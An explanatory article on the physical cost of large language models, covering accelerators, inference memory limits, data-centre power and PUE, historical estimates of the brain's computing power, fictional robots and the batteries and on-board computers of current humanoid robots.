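# The physical cost of large language models: chips, data centres and electricity, and how they differ from the robots people expected

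## Chips, data centres and units of energy

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces its own text one piece at a time. Its physical cost is the chips, buildings, electricity and cooling water needed to keep it running, and the money spent on them.

For most of a century, people who imagined an artificial mind tended to give it a body. A robot of that kind carries its own computer and battery, so ten robots cost roughly ten times as much as one. Language models instead run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of chips and are often far from the people using them. A user's phone or laptop does little more than send text and show the reply. The two forms may yet be combined. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks the world's energy, expects robots and vehicles with AI to need processing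 on board, because they must sense and react without delay (*Key Questions on Energy and AI*, 2026). For now, though, whether AI is environmentally and economically sustainable depends mostly on data centres.

### Tokens, training and inference

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. A token is the piece a model reads or writes in one step, often a short word or part of a longer one. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of a model it released in July 2026, reports a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens.

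Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. The computers run the model over a stretch of text, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a huge amount of text. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the two models in that series has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the first stage of its training covered 33 trillion tokens.

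Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the trained model. Training takes weeks and happens before release, while inference has to respond within seconds and continues for as long as people use the model. The IEA judges that inference already uses clearly more energy than training.

Training and running a large language model both consist mainly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Both run on accelerators, chips built to do many of these operations in parallel. The best-known kinds are GPUs, which NVIDIA and others sell, and Google's TPUs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s counts how many a machine does each second. According to the figures in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, one GB300 chip can reach 15,000 trillion FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and draws up to 1,400 watts. It does fewer operations a second on longer numbers, so FLOP/s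 figures are comparable only when the numbers have the same length.

NVIDIA sells these chips by the rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator. According to NVIDIA, one GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and 20 terabytes (TB) of GPU memory.

### The path of one request

When someone types a question on a phone, the phone sends the text over the internet to the provider, where a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming work, passes it to a group of servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults in its Claude models in August and September 2025, describes this step in unusual detail. Anthropic ran Claude on three families of accelerator and kept separate pools of servers for ordinary requests and for very long ones. Its routing was "sticky", so a follow-up question usually went to the server that had handled the one before.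 In the worst hour, on 31 August, a routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4.

The servers then work in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the accelerators process all the tokens of the question at once and store intermediate results for each in a KV cache (KV stands for key and value, the two kinds of result). In the second, called decode, they calculate how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one, draw one at random from the likelier candidates, add it to the text and repeat. The cache saves them from reprocessing the whole text at every step, but each new token still usually takes its own pass through the model, as explained in *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online engineering textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. An answer therefore appears on the screen a little at a time.

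Providers often run prefill and decode on different servers. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), DeepSeek was doing this by early 2025, with load balancers in front of each service and an optional cache that both could use. In one 24-hour period, DeepSeek's system processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. For 56% of the input, it reused earlier results stored on disk instead of recomputing them.

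The phone, through all of this, only displays text.

### Why one answer takes many chips

Inference in data centres used to run on a single chip, while training needed a supercomputer. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes how language models changed this. The most obvious reason is their size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, by NVIDIA's specification, so it takes five chips just to hold the parameters, before counting any user's cache. In practice engineers use more. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, specifies 16 GB200 chips or 32 older H200 chips for one copy of the model. Anthropic also splits its models across "tens of chips or more".

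Moving numbers from memory limits a chip's speed more than multiplying them does. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 as a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, here 104 billion parameters. If a single GB300 chip had enough memory for the whole model, it could do the arithmetic for one token, about two FLOP per active parameter or 208 billion FLOP, in 14 millionths of a second at full speed. Fetching those parameters, which take up 52 GB, from memory that delivers 8 TB a second would take 6.5 thousandths of a second, more than 400 times as long. Sixteen chips could read from their sixteen memories at once, cutting the ideal fetch time to 0.4 thousandths of a second.

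Real systems are much slower than this sum suggests. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports a measured speed of 118 tokens a second for each user on 16 GB300 chips, or about 8.5 thousandths of a second per token. The speed rose to 370 tokens a second with speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses together. The sum leaves out the time spent reading caches and moving data between chips, and this traffic grows with the number of chips.

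Ma and Patterson calculate that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of their memory rose only 17-fold. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) confirmed by measurement that arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode. They also found that total energy rises linearly with the length of the answer. Their largest model had only 32 billion parameters, so the exact figures will not apply to a model like Kimi K3. The memory limit on decode should still apply, and Ma and Patterson describe it for large models too.

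The remedy is to serve many people at once. When the chips have fetched the parameters for one user's token, they can use the same parameters for everybody else's before fetching the next batch. Each user still brings a separate cache, which the chips must read as well. *All About Transformer Inference* puts this into a formula for the shortest possible time per step when memory is the limit:

time per step = (number of users × cache per user + size of model) ÷ total memory speed

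The textbook's example is a model of 30 billion parameters on 16 of Google's TPUs. With four users, a step takes at least 2.5 thousandths of a second. With 256 users, it takes about 21 thousandths, partly because arithmetic has also become a limit. Each person's text arrives about eight times more slowly, at 48 tokens a second instead of 400, but the chips together produce about 12,000 tokens a second, up from 1,600. The electricity and the price of the chips are therefore spread over nearly eight times as many tokens. This means a figure for the energy of "one answer" depends heavily on how many other people's answers the same chips were producing at the time, which the user never sees.

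### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in watt-hours. It equals power multiplied by time, just as distance equals speed multiplied by time. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, and the megawatt (MW), gigawatt (GW) and terawatt (TW) are each a thousand times the unit before.

A year has 8,760 hours. A site that draws 1 GW without a break therefore uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The same multiplication works at every scale:

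| What draws the power | Power | Energy in a year at that power |
|---|---|---|
| One GB300 accelerator, at its maximum | 1.4 kW | 12.3 MWh |
| The 72 accelerators in one rack | 101 kW | 883 MWh |
| A traditional data centre | 10 to 25 MW | 88 to 219 GWh |
| A large AI data centre | 100 MW | 876 GWh |
| A 1 GW site | 1 GW | 8.76 TWh |

The two data-centre sizes come from the IEA's topic page *Artificial intelligence*, which also equates 100 MW with the annual electricity use of 100,000 households. A megawatt is a unit of power and annual use is an amount of energy, so the comparison holds only if the site runs at 100 MW all year, which works out to 8.76 MWh per household. News reports often mix the two units as well, which can make a figure wrong by a factor of thousands.

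The IEA estimates that data centres of every kind used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW throughout the year.

### Capacity and consumption

The figure in a headline about a new data centre is nearly always its capacity, the most power the site could draw. Its energy consumption depends on how much power it actually draws over time. A 1 GW site would use 8.76 TWh a year at full capacity, but about 5.3 TWh if it averaged 60% of capacity.

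The gap between a data centre's capacity and its average consumption can be wide in its early years. Operators install servers gradually, and the IEA finds that they often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Demand also changes quickly, as the power drawn by servers in an AI data centre repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Planners may therefore build too much if they size power lines to capacity, or too little to meet the peaks if they rely on average consumption.

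"Capacity" can also mean either the power of the computers alone or that of the whole site, including the cooling. A developer who announces 1 GW of computers may need well over 1 GW from the grid.

### Power usage effectiveness

A data centre uses more energy than its computers do. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the building's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy reached the computers. If the computers use 100 units of energy, a building with a PUE of 1.6 uses 160, of which 60 go to cooling, power conversion and other overheads. At a PUE of 1.2, the building uses 120 and the overheads take 20. The lower PUE cuts overhead energy by two-thirds and total energy by a quarter.

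According to the IEA, the best large sites have a power usage effectiveness (total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment) of 1.1 to 1.2, while older sites and those that companies run for themselves are at 1.5 to 1.7. Builders determine much of the difference when they choose the cooling system and location, because old buildings are hard to convert and a cool climate lets a site use outside air for more of the year.

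PUE measures how efficiently a building supplies energy to its computers, not how efficiently the computers use it, so a data centre with a low PUE can still have a high electricity bill. Suppose new chips did the same work with 50 units of energy instead of 100, while overheads stayed at 20. Total energy would fall from 120 to 70, but PUE would worsen from 1.2 to 1.4. In practice, overheads would also fall somewhat, because the chips would give off less heat.

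### Four kinds of cost

Of the physical resources that large language models use, people argue most about electricity. It matters both as energy, which power plants have to generate, and as power, which the local grid has to deliver at the busiest hour.

Chips, racks and buildings take materials and factory time to make, in addition to the electricity they use once running. Supply can be tight, and memory is an example. A gigabyte of the fast memory that accelerators use takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

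A data centre's environmental impact consists of carbon emissions and water use. The carbon dioxide comes from the power plants that supply the site and the factories that make its equipment, so even a data centre that runs on clean electricity causes emissions. Most of the water is used for cooling, either at the site or at the power plants.

The IEA estimates the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre, including computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant. A 1 GW site would therefore cost $40 billion to $50 billion. Running it at full power for a year would use 8.76 TWh of electricity, which would cost about $700 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

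## The robots and thinking machines people expected

Long before anyone could build an artificial mind, fiction writers imagined it mainly as either a robot that carries its mind in its body or a single giant computer that people consult from a distance. Scientists and inventors later estimated how much computing hardware a mind would need. Several of their best-known estimates are close to the arithmetic speed of one modern chip, so they don't explain why today's data centres are so large.

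### Robots that carry their own minds

The Czech writer Karel Čapek made the word "robot" famous with a play he wrote in 1920. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), an island factory makes workers out of artificial living matter. They are the size of people, because the limbs of twelve-foot models kept snapping off. Each has its own brain, lives on food and lasts at most about twenty years. The factory mixes the ingredients for a thousand at a time and has 347,000 robots in its warehouse.

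In Čapek's play, a robot costs $150 with its clothes, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and works for three-quarters of a cent an hour, "food and all". If it worked without a break for twenty years, its purchase price would come to less than a tenth of a cent an hour, so nearly all the cost of robot labour would be upkeep. By contrast, five years of electricity for an AI data centre would add less than a tenth to the cost of building it. The play's only hint of an energy bill comes when the factory manager asks a New York buyer to send coal as part payment for 5,000 robots.

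The robots in *I, Robot* (1950), a collection of stories by the American writer Isaac Asimov, are metal machines. Each has a "positronic brain", a fictional device of platinum and iridium about the size of a human brain, and can work on another planet without help from a computer elsewhere.

Both writers assumed that a mind fits in a body of roughly human size, that each body has its own supply of energy, and that doing more work requires more bodies. Under those assumptions, the materials and energy used by AI would be spread thinly over homes, farms and factories, and no town would need a new power line to supply it. Neither writer was making an engineering forecast, though. Čapek thought critics focused too much on his robots and said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in an online introduction to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

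### One computer for everyone

Asimov also described the opposite arrangement in his 1956 short story *The Last Question*, where a single computer, Multivac, is miles long and lies in underground chambers. Two attendants feed it data, rephrase questions to suit it and translate its answers.

Later in the story, each planet has one "Planetary AC" (AC stands for automatic computer), and these machines grow for a thousand years until each covers a hundred square miles. An invention then shrinks them, and a family travelling between the stars has its own computer, a metal rod as long as their ship. Many thousands of years after that, people share a computer again. A man takes a two-inch cube from his pocket that is "nothing in itself" but connects him to the Galactic AC, a machine he has never seen. It is a thousand feet across and serves all of humanity from a small world of its own.

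The story is about energy, but not about the energy its computers use. Multivac's answers let people power the whole Earth from a one-mile solar station in orbit, and the ship's computer draws on power stations in space. The characters worry that humanity's demand for energy is rising even faster than its population, but they don't attribute any of that rise to computing.

The pocket cube and its distant machine resemble a phone and a data centre much more closely than any of the robots do. But Asimov was wrong about the number of machines, because no single computer serves everyone. Several companies each run many copies of their models in many buildings, and a data centre is large partly because it runs so many copies at once. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 needs only 16 chips for one copy. Čapek came closer on this point, since his factory turns out identical workers by the thousand.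 Companies are also building humanoid robots with a battery and a computer on board, so the older picture may yet come true in part.

### Estimates of the hardware a mind needs

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, compared the brain with a computer by memory. In a 1947 lecture quoted in kube-dojo's *The Imitation Game*, he put the human brain's capacity at "about ten thousand million binary digits", or 10 billion bits. The computer he was designing, the ACE, would hold about 200,000.

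Three years later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough for a machine to do well. This was more a judgement than a calculation, based on estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of the capacity held visual impressions, which typed conversation would not need. He thought the programming would be the hard part. Kimi K3's parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, about 11,000 times Turing's figure for the test but within the range he gave for the brain.

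Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated speed instead. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had already written robot vision software that did a similar job. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. The software needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

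In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its cells. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he kept a figure of about 10¹⁶ for imitating what each region of the brain does, and put the figure for simulating every neuron and connection in more detail at about 10¹⁹.

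The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to one that follows the signals between neurons, which send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. He sets out the calculation in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

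1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one spike at one synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which brings the total to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also included the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, and the total fell in the same range. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

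### Why the estimates disagree

Kurzweil and Carlsmith did nearly the same multiplication, and their results differ mostly because they assumed different rates. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second at each connection, while Carlsmith thought neurons fire once a second or less. Using Carlsmith's rate would reduce Kurzweil's estimate from 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

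Moravec's method has other weak points. The retina does more than find edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion and adapt to changes in light, for example. Carlsmith used neural networks trained to predict the retina's output to estimate, with little confidence, that a network for the whole retina would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from the retina to the brain is just as uncertain. Moravec scaled by volume, but *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of his own forecasts, records that an earlier estimate scaled by number of neurons was ten times lower. Carlsmith found defensible scaling factors from a thousand to a million.

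The larger disagreement is about how much of the brain's detail matters. Moravec's figure is for software that does the work of a few hundred neurons at a time without modelling any of them, and he granted that representing every neuron would raise the requirement, "maybe a lot". Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 study Carlsmith reviews, gave figures from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. The published estimates listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* range from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

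Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, a rule called Landauer's principle, and the brain runs on about 20 W. Sandberg used these two facts to calculate a rough upper limit for the brain of about 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith did not think the argument was conclusive, but he doubted that matching the brain would take more computation than this.

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river but not how few would do. Even a correct estimate would not explain how to build a machine that matches the brain. Biologists have had a map of the connections among all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

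### The brain's 20 watts and one chip

Dividing each estimate by the GB300's top speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second gives the number of chips needed, and multiplying that number by the chip's maximum draw of 1,400 W gives the power. This generously assumes that the chips run at full speed and that Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations count as FLOP.

| Estimate | Operations a second | GB300 chips | Power of those chips |
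|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of main range | 10¹³ | 0.0007 | 0.9 W |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.007 | 9 W |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 0.07 | 93 W |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 | 1.9 kW |
| Carlsmith, high end of main range | 10¹⁷ | 6.7 | 9.3 kW |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation, 2005 | 10¹⁹ | 670 | 930 kW |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 67,000 | 93 MW |

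Kurzweil's first figure comes to slightly more than one chip, Carlsmith's central figure to less than a tenth of a chip, and Moravec's to less than a hundredth. The chip is several times slower with longer, more precise numbers, but that does not change the comparison much.

How the brain's efficiency compares with the chip's depends almost entirely on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows, though people often cite its 20 W to show how wasteful computers are. If the estimate of 10¹⁵ is right, the brain uses about a fifth of the power the chip would need for the same work. At 10¹³ the chip would be about 20 times as efficient as the brain, and at 10¹⁷ the brain would be more than 450 times as efficient as the chip.

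The requirement looks much larger when memory is counted. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so storing that much would take about 350 chips, which could draw 490 kW. By Moravec's figures, matching a brain would take less than 1% of one chip for arithmetic but several racks of chips for memory. Carlsmith warned that a computer with enough FLOP/s might still not match a brain, because its memory and the speed at which it moves data also limit it.

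Language models have the same imbalance. To produce the 118 tokens a second that the vLLM developers measured for each user, Kimi K3 needs about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The developers used 16 GB300 chips, which the model needs mainly for their memory. Together, the chips can draw 22 kW, as much as 1,100 human brains. The FLOP/s figure suggests that the forecasters were not far off about how much arithmetic one artificial mind would need, but it does not confirm the brain estimates, since a language model cannot do everything a person can.

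Kurzweil's price forecast was further off. By Carlsmith's figures, NVIDIA's V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a two-thousandth of what Kurzweil expected for 2023. The real gap was probably smaller, because he counted simpler operations and chips for home computers cost less.

### What the estimates left out

An estimate of the hardware needed to run a mind leaves out the computing needed to create one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and about 10¹⁹, a billion times more, to train. This is the main reason he thought that hardware as powerful as the brain did not mean brain-like AI was near.

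Moravec did foresee training. He pointed out that animals have to learn individually, whereas one machine can copy what another has learned. He therefore expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning, and the makers to copy the results into large numbers of robots with modest processors. This is close to how companies now train language models, except that the trained copies mostly run in data centres, not inside robots as he expected.

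The largest models mostly run in data centres, and memory is one reason. A household robot would need more than a terabyte of fast memory to hold a model like Kimi K3, and only one family would use it, while the same chips in a data centre can serve many people at once. Čapek's robots worked until somebody blew a whistle, but people ask a language model questions in short bursts, so a private set of chips would stand idle for most of the day.

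The size of the whole system then depends on the number of users. If a million people each used a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s mind at the same moment, the chips would need 93 MW, about as much power as a large AI data centre. Kurzweil multiplied his figure for one brain by 10 billion to represent the whole human race, which gave 2 × 10²⁶ calculations a second, and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2049. He did not work out the power it would need, which on GB300 chips would be about 19 TW, roughly five times the average output of all the world's power stations.

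### Robots in the public's picture of AI

Many people still thought of robots when they heard the words "artificial intelligence" in the late 2010s. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), surveyed 1,078 people in the UK from an online panel that the market research firm GfK managed for the BBC. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population. They found that 85% of respondents said they had heard of AI, and 622 people wrote an answer when asked how they would describe it to a friend. Of those answers, 42% described computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, which the researchers accepted as a plausible definition, and 25% (156 answers) mentioned robots.

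The researchers write in their abstract that 25% "thought it meant robots", which is more than the count supports. Someone who mentions robots may know that AI is software, and the 156 are only 14% of everyone surveyed. Fourteen people mentioned fiction, and every work they named was a film or a television series, most often the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*.

The survey dates from before ChatGPT, so the share may well have changed, and newer work does not settle whether it has. Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* reports on a survey of 18,000 people in nine countries by the technology firm Hexagon. In the UK, 52% worried that something might go wrong when they interacted with a robot, against 42% across all the countries and 29% in South Korea. LSE's *Explaining our feelings about robots* describes research that asked 9,274 people in the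 UK and US to imagine a robot and list the areas where robots work. The researchers sorted the answers into 28 kinds, from education to industry. Both studies asked about robots from the start, so neither could show whether people think of a robot when they hear "AI". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a UK survey report, criticises earlier studies for treating AI as a single thing instead of asking about particular uses.

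People seem to find AI more frightening when it has a body. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in which people feared AI in household devices and self-driving cars more than AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease.

News articles still illustrate AI with pictures of robots. *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, part of the AI Myths website, includes among its examples an article on AI in insurance illustrated with a toy robot. It argues that such pictures mislead readers about what AI is, and objects that many of the robots are white by default or absurdly sexualised. It cites the anthropologist Beth Singler, who collected 79 versions of a popular image in which a human hand touches a robot's. The human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78. The page recommends using a picture of a humanoid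 robot only when the article is about humanoid robots.

The usual defence of robot pictures is that they are a harmless shorthand for AI, as an envelope is for email. Even AI Myths accepts that an ordinary robot picture beside the wrong article is harmless, and often funny. Cave and colleagues say that confusing robots with AI is understandable, because robotics and AI overlap and films usually give AI a body. But they worry that it draws attention to killer robots and away from problems such as biased algorithms.

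Using a robot as shorthand for AI is less harmless when the subject is the physical resources AI needs. A picture of a robot suggests a machine that runs on its own battery, so a reader has no reason to think of power lines, cooling water or a building full of chips. This is an inference, as Cave and colleagues did not ask about any of these. Changing the picture would not necessarily help, because the other common illustrations, glowing blue brains and swirls of data, also leave out the data centre.

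## A humanoid robot's battery and computer

Several companies now sell humanoid robots, which are roughly the shape and size of a person, and publish enough about them to show how much power one uses. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand do any work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Most of the others went into entertainment.

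### The average power of two robots

The company 1X took advance orders for its home robot NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. The specifications in 1X's *NEO* include an 842 watt-hour (Wh) battery and a running time of four hours, which gives an average power draw of about 210 W. The H2 Plus, a bigger and heavier humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, has a 972 Wh battery that lasts about three hours, so it averages about 324 W.

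Both robots carry a Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, with a top speed of 2,070 trillion FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. That is about a seventh of a GB300's speed, although the Thor figure applies only when the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. A Unitree brochure lists the computer's power as 40 to 130 W, depending on the setting.

| | NEO | H2 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 30 kg | 70 kg |
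| Battery | 842 Wh | 972 Wh |
| Running time | 4 hours | about 3 hours |
| Average power | 210 W | 324 W |
| Jetson Thor | 40 to 130 W | 40 to 130 W |
| Motors and everything else | 80 to 170 W | 194 to 284 W |

Computing therefore takes between 19% and 62% of NEO's power, and between 12% and 40% of the H2 Plus's. The ranges are wide because neither maker states which setting its running time assumes. The H2 Plus's real share is somewhat higher, because the bottom row includes the power used by its two ordinary Intel processors. A Thor at its top setting would by itself empty NEO's battery in six and a half hours.

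Other robots use more power. *F.03 Battery Development*, from the Californian company Figure, describes the battery of its Figure 03 humanoid. The battery stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts five hours "at peak performance", an average of 460 W, which is a third of what one GB300 accelerator can draw.

### Getting through a working shift

The IEA found that some multi-purpose robots run for only one to two hours on a charge. *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the battery maker LG Energy Solution gives two to four hours for most humanoids, compared with an industrial shift of eight to twelve. Battery life depends heavily on the task. Boston Dynamics' specification for its factory robot Atlas, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), lists four hours in normal use and two with heavy lifting, so heavy lifting doubles the average power.

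The IEA calculates that robots would need batteries with about twice today's energy density, the energy stored per kilogram, to work as long as a person does. At the current rate of improvement, that would take around ten years. The calculation starts from 110 Wh per kilogram, about the average for industrial robots, and assumes that robots become no more efficient. Doubling the density would be enough for a robot like Atlas, which would go from four hours to eight, but a robot that now runs for one or two hours would still stop after two to four.

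A denser battery is a better way to extend a robot's running time than a bigger one. NEO would need a 1.7 kWh battery to run for eight hours at its average power. At 110 Wh per kilogram, that battery would weigh about 15 kg, half as much as the whole robot does now, and the motors would use more power to carry it.

Makers already keep robots working by swapping their batteries. Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps its own battery in three minutes. The Walker S3, which the Chinese company UBTech launched in November 2026, works eight-hour shifts on two batteries that swap in 30 seconds, according to Faisal (2026), in *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts*. The IEA says swapping keeps robots busier but adds cost, suits only some workplaces and restricts the battery's design, because the battery has to come out easily.

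Agility Robotics, an American company, is relying on fast charging instead. Its next robot, Digit 5, should run for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging, according to IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026). The previous model worked two minutes for every minute on the charger. The new ratio of ten to one would raise the most a robot could work in a day from 16 hours to nearly 22, but a robot working that long would need more than 14 charges a day. UBTech rates each Walker S3 battery for 3,000 charges, and a battery with that rating would last about seven months in a Digit 5 at that rate. Agility's supplier, Nyobolt, describes its batteries as long-lived, but neither company has published a figure for how long they last. Early trials should begin in the first half of 2027.

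### Why robots may stay expensive

The IEA reports that humanoids for industrial use cost at least $100,000, though some producers hope to reach $20,000 to $30,000. *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot*, a page from the reseller Robots Asia, lists the basic H2 at about $29,900 in China and $40,900 abroad, but the low price is not evidence that it can do a factory job. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, from a company with which it has financial ties, and the price may cover more than the machines.

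Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that robot prices will fall the way computer prices did. He points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that chips became cheaper because engineers kept shrinking the electric currents that represent a 1 or a 0, by a factor of about 4 million, whereas a robot that lifts a box still has to lift the whole box. He thinks a robot's parts might, "just perhaps", be four times as large as they need to be, which would allow prices to fall by a factor of four. That would bring a $100,000 robot down to $25,000, in the middle of the range that producers hope for. It leaves little room for the much lower prices that would make robot labour cost pennies an hour.

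### What runs on the robot and what runs in a data centre

A humanoid's software falls roughly into layers, and the fastest has to run on the robot. A walking robot is always close to falling, so its software corrects its balance hundreds of times a second, as Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) explains. At 500 corrections a second, each has to be ready within two milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, so a data centre 500 km away would take at least five milliseconds to reply, even if it computed the answer instantly. Real connections are slower, and Wi-Fi sometimes drops out. NEO's hands can move at 8 metres a second, so if a reply took a tenth of a second, a hand at full speed would travel 80 cm before the correction arrived.

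A vision-language-action model sits above the balance software and turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into arm and hand movements. UBTech runs this kind of model on the Walker S3 itself, and Unitree also uses the Thor for inference and control on board.

The on-board computer limits how large such a model can be. The Thor in the H2 Plus has 128 GB of memory, and Kimi K3 would need eleven times as much. The Thor can read its memory at 273 GB a second, about a thirtieth of the speed of a GB300's memory. If a robot's model has to run ten times a second, the Thor can read at most 27 GB each time, enough for about 55 billion parameters at 4 bits each. At a hundred times a second, the limit is about 5 billion.

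Slower tasks, such as holding a conversation, planning a day's chores or keeping records for a fleet of robots, can run on computers outside the robot. A factory could put a server in its own building, which the IEA counts as "edge computing" along with computation on the device. 1X describes NEO's language model as "built-in", but the robot also has Wi-Fi and 5G, and 1X does not state whether any of its answers come from a data centre. For chores NEO cannot do, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee supervises the robot remotely, and the robot learns from the session.

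Training happens off the robot. Unitree supplies the H2 Plus with NVIDIA's Isaac software. Developers use it to train a policy, the program that turns sensor readings into movements, on a simulated robot and then copy the policy to a real one. Humanoids now learn to walk largely in simulation, because a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking. Boston Dynamics (2026) plans to train Atlas with foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs. Such training runs on many accelerators at once, usually in a data centre.

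A humanoid is therefore partly a data centre product, much as Moravec expected when he assigned the learning to big computers "at the factory". The battery figures exclude the energy used in training. Each robot's share of that energy falls as more robots use the result, and once one Atlas has learned a skill, Boston Dynamics can pass it to the whole fleet.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s Moravec and other roboticists noticed that computers did well at things adults find hard, such as board games and intelligence tests, but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, which has refined animals' senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years but produced abstract reasoning only recently. Walking across a room feels easy only because people are unaware of the work their brains do.

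Language models write and program for hundreds of millions of people, but Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* found no humanoids doing substantial work at scale. UBTech says its robots are at best half as productive as the workers they are meant to replace, and they do only simple jobs such as stacking boxes.

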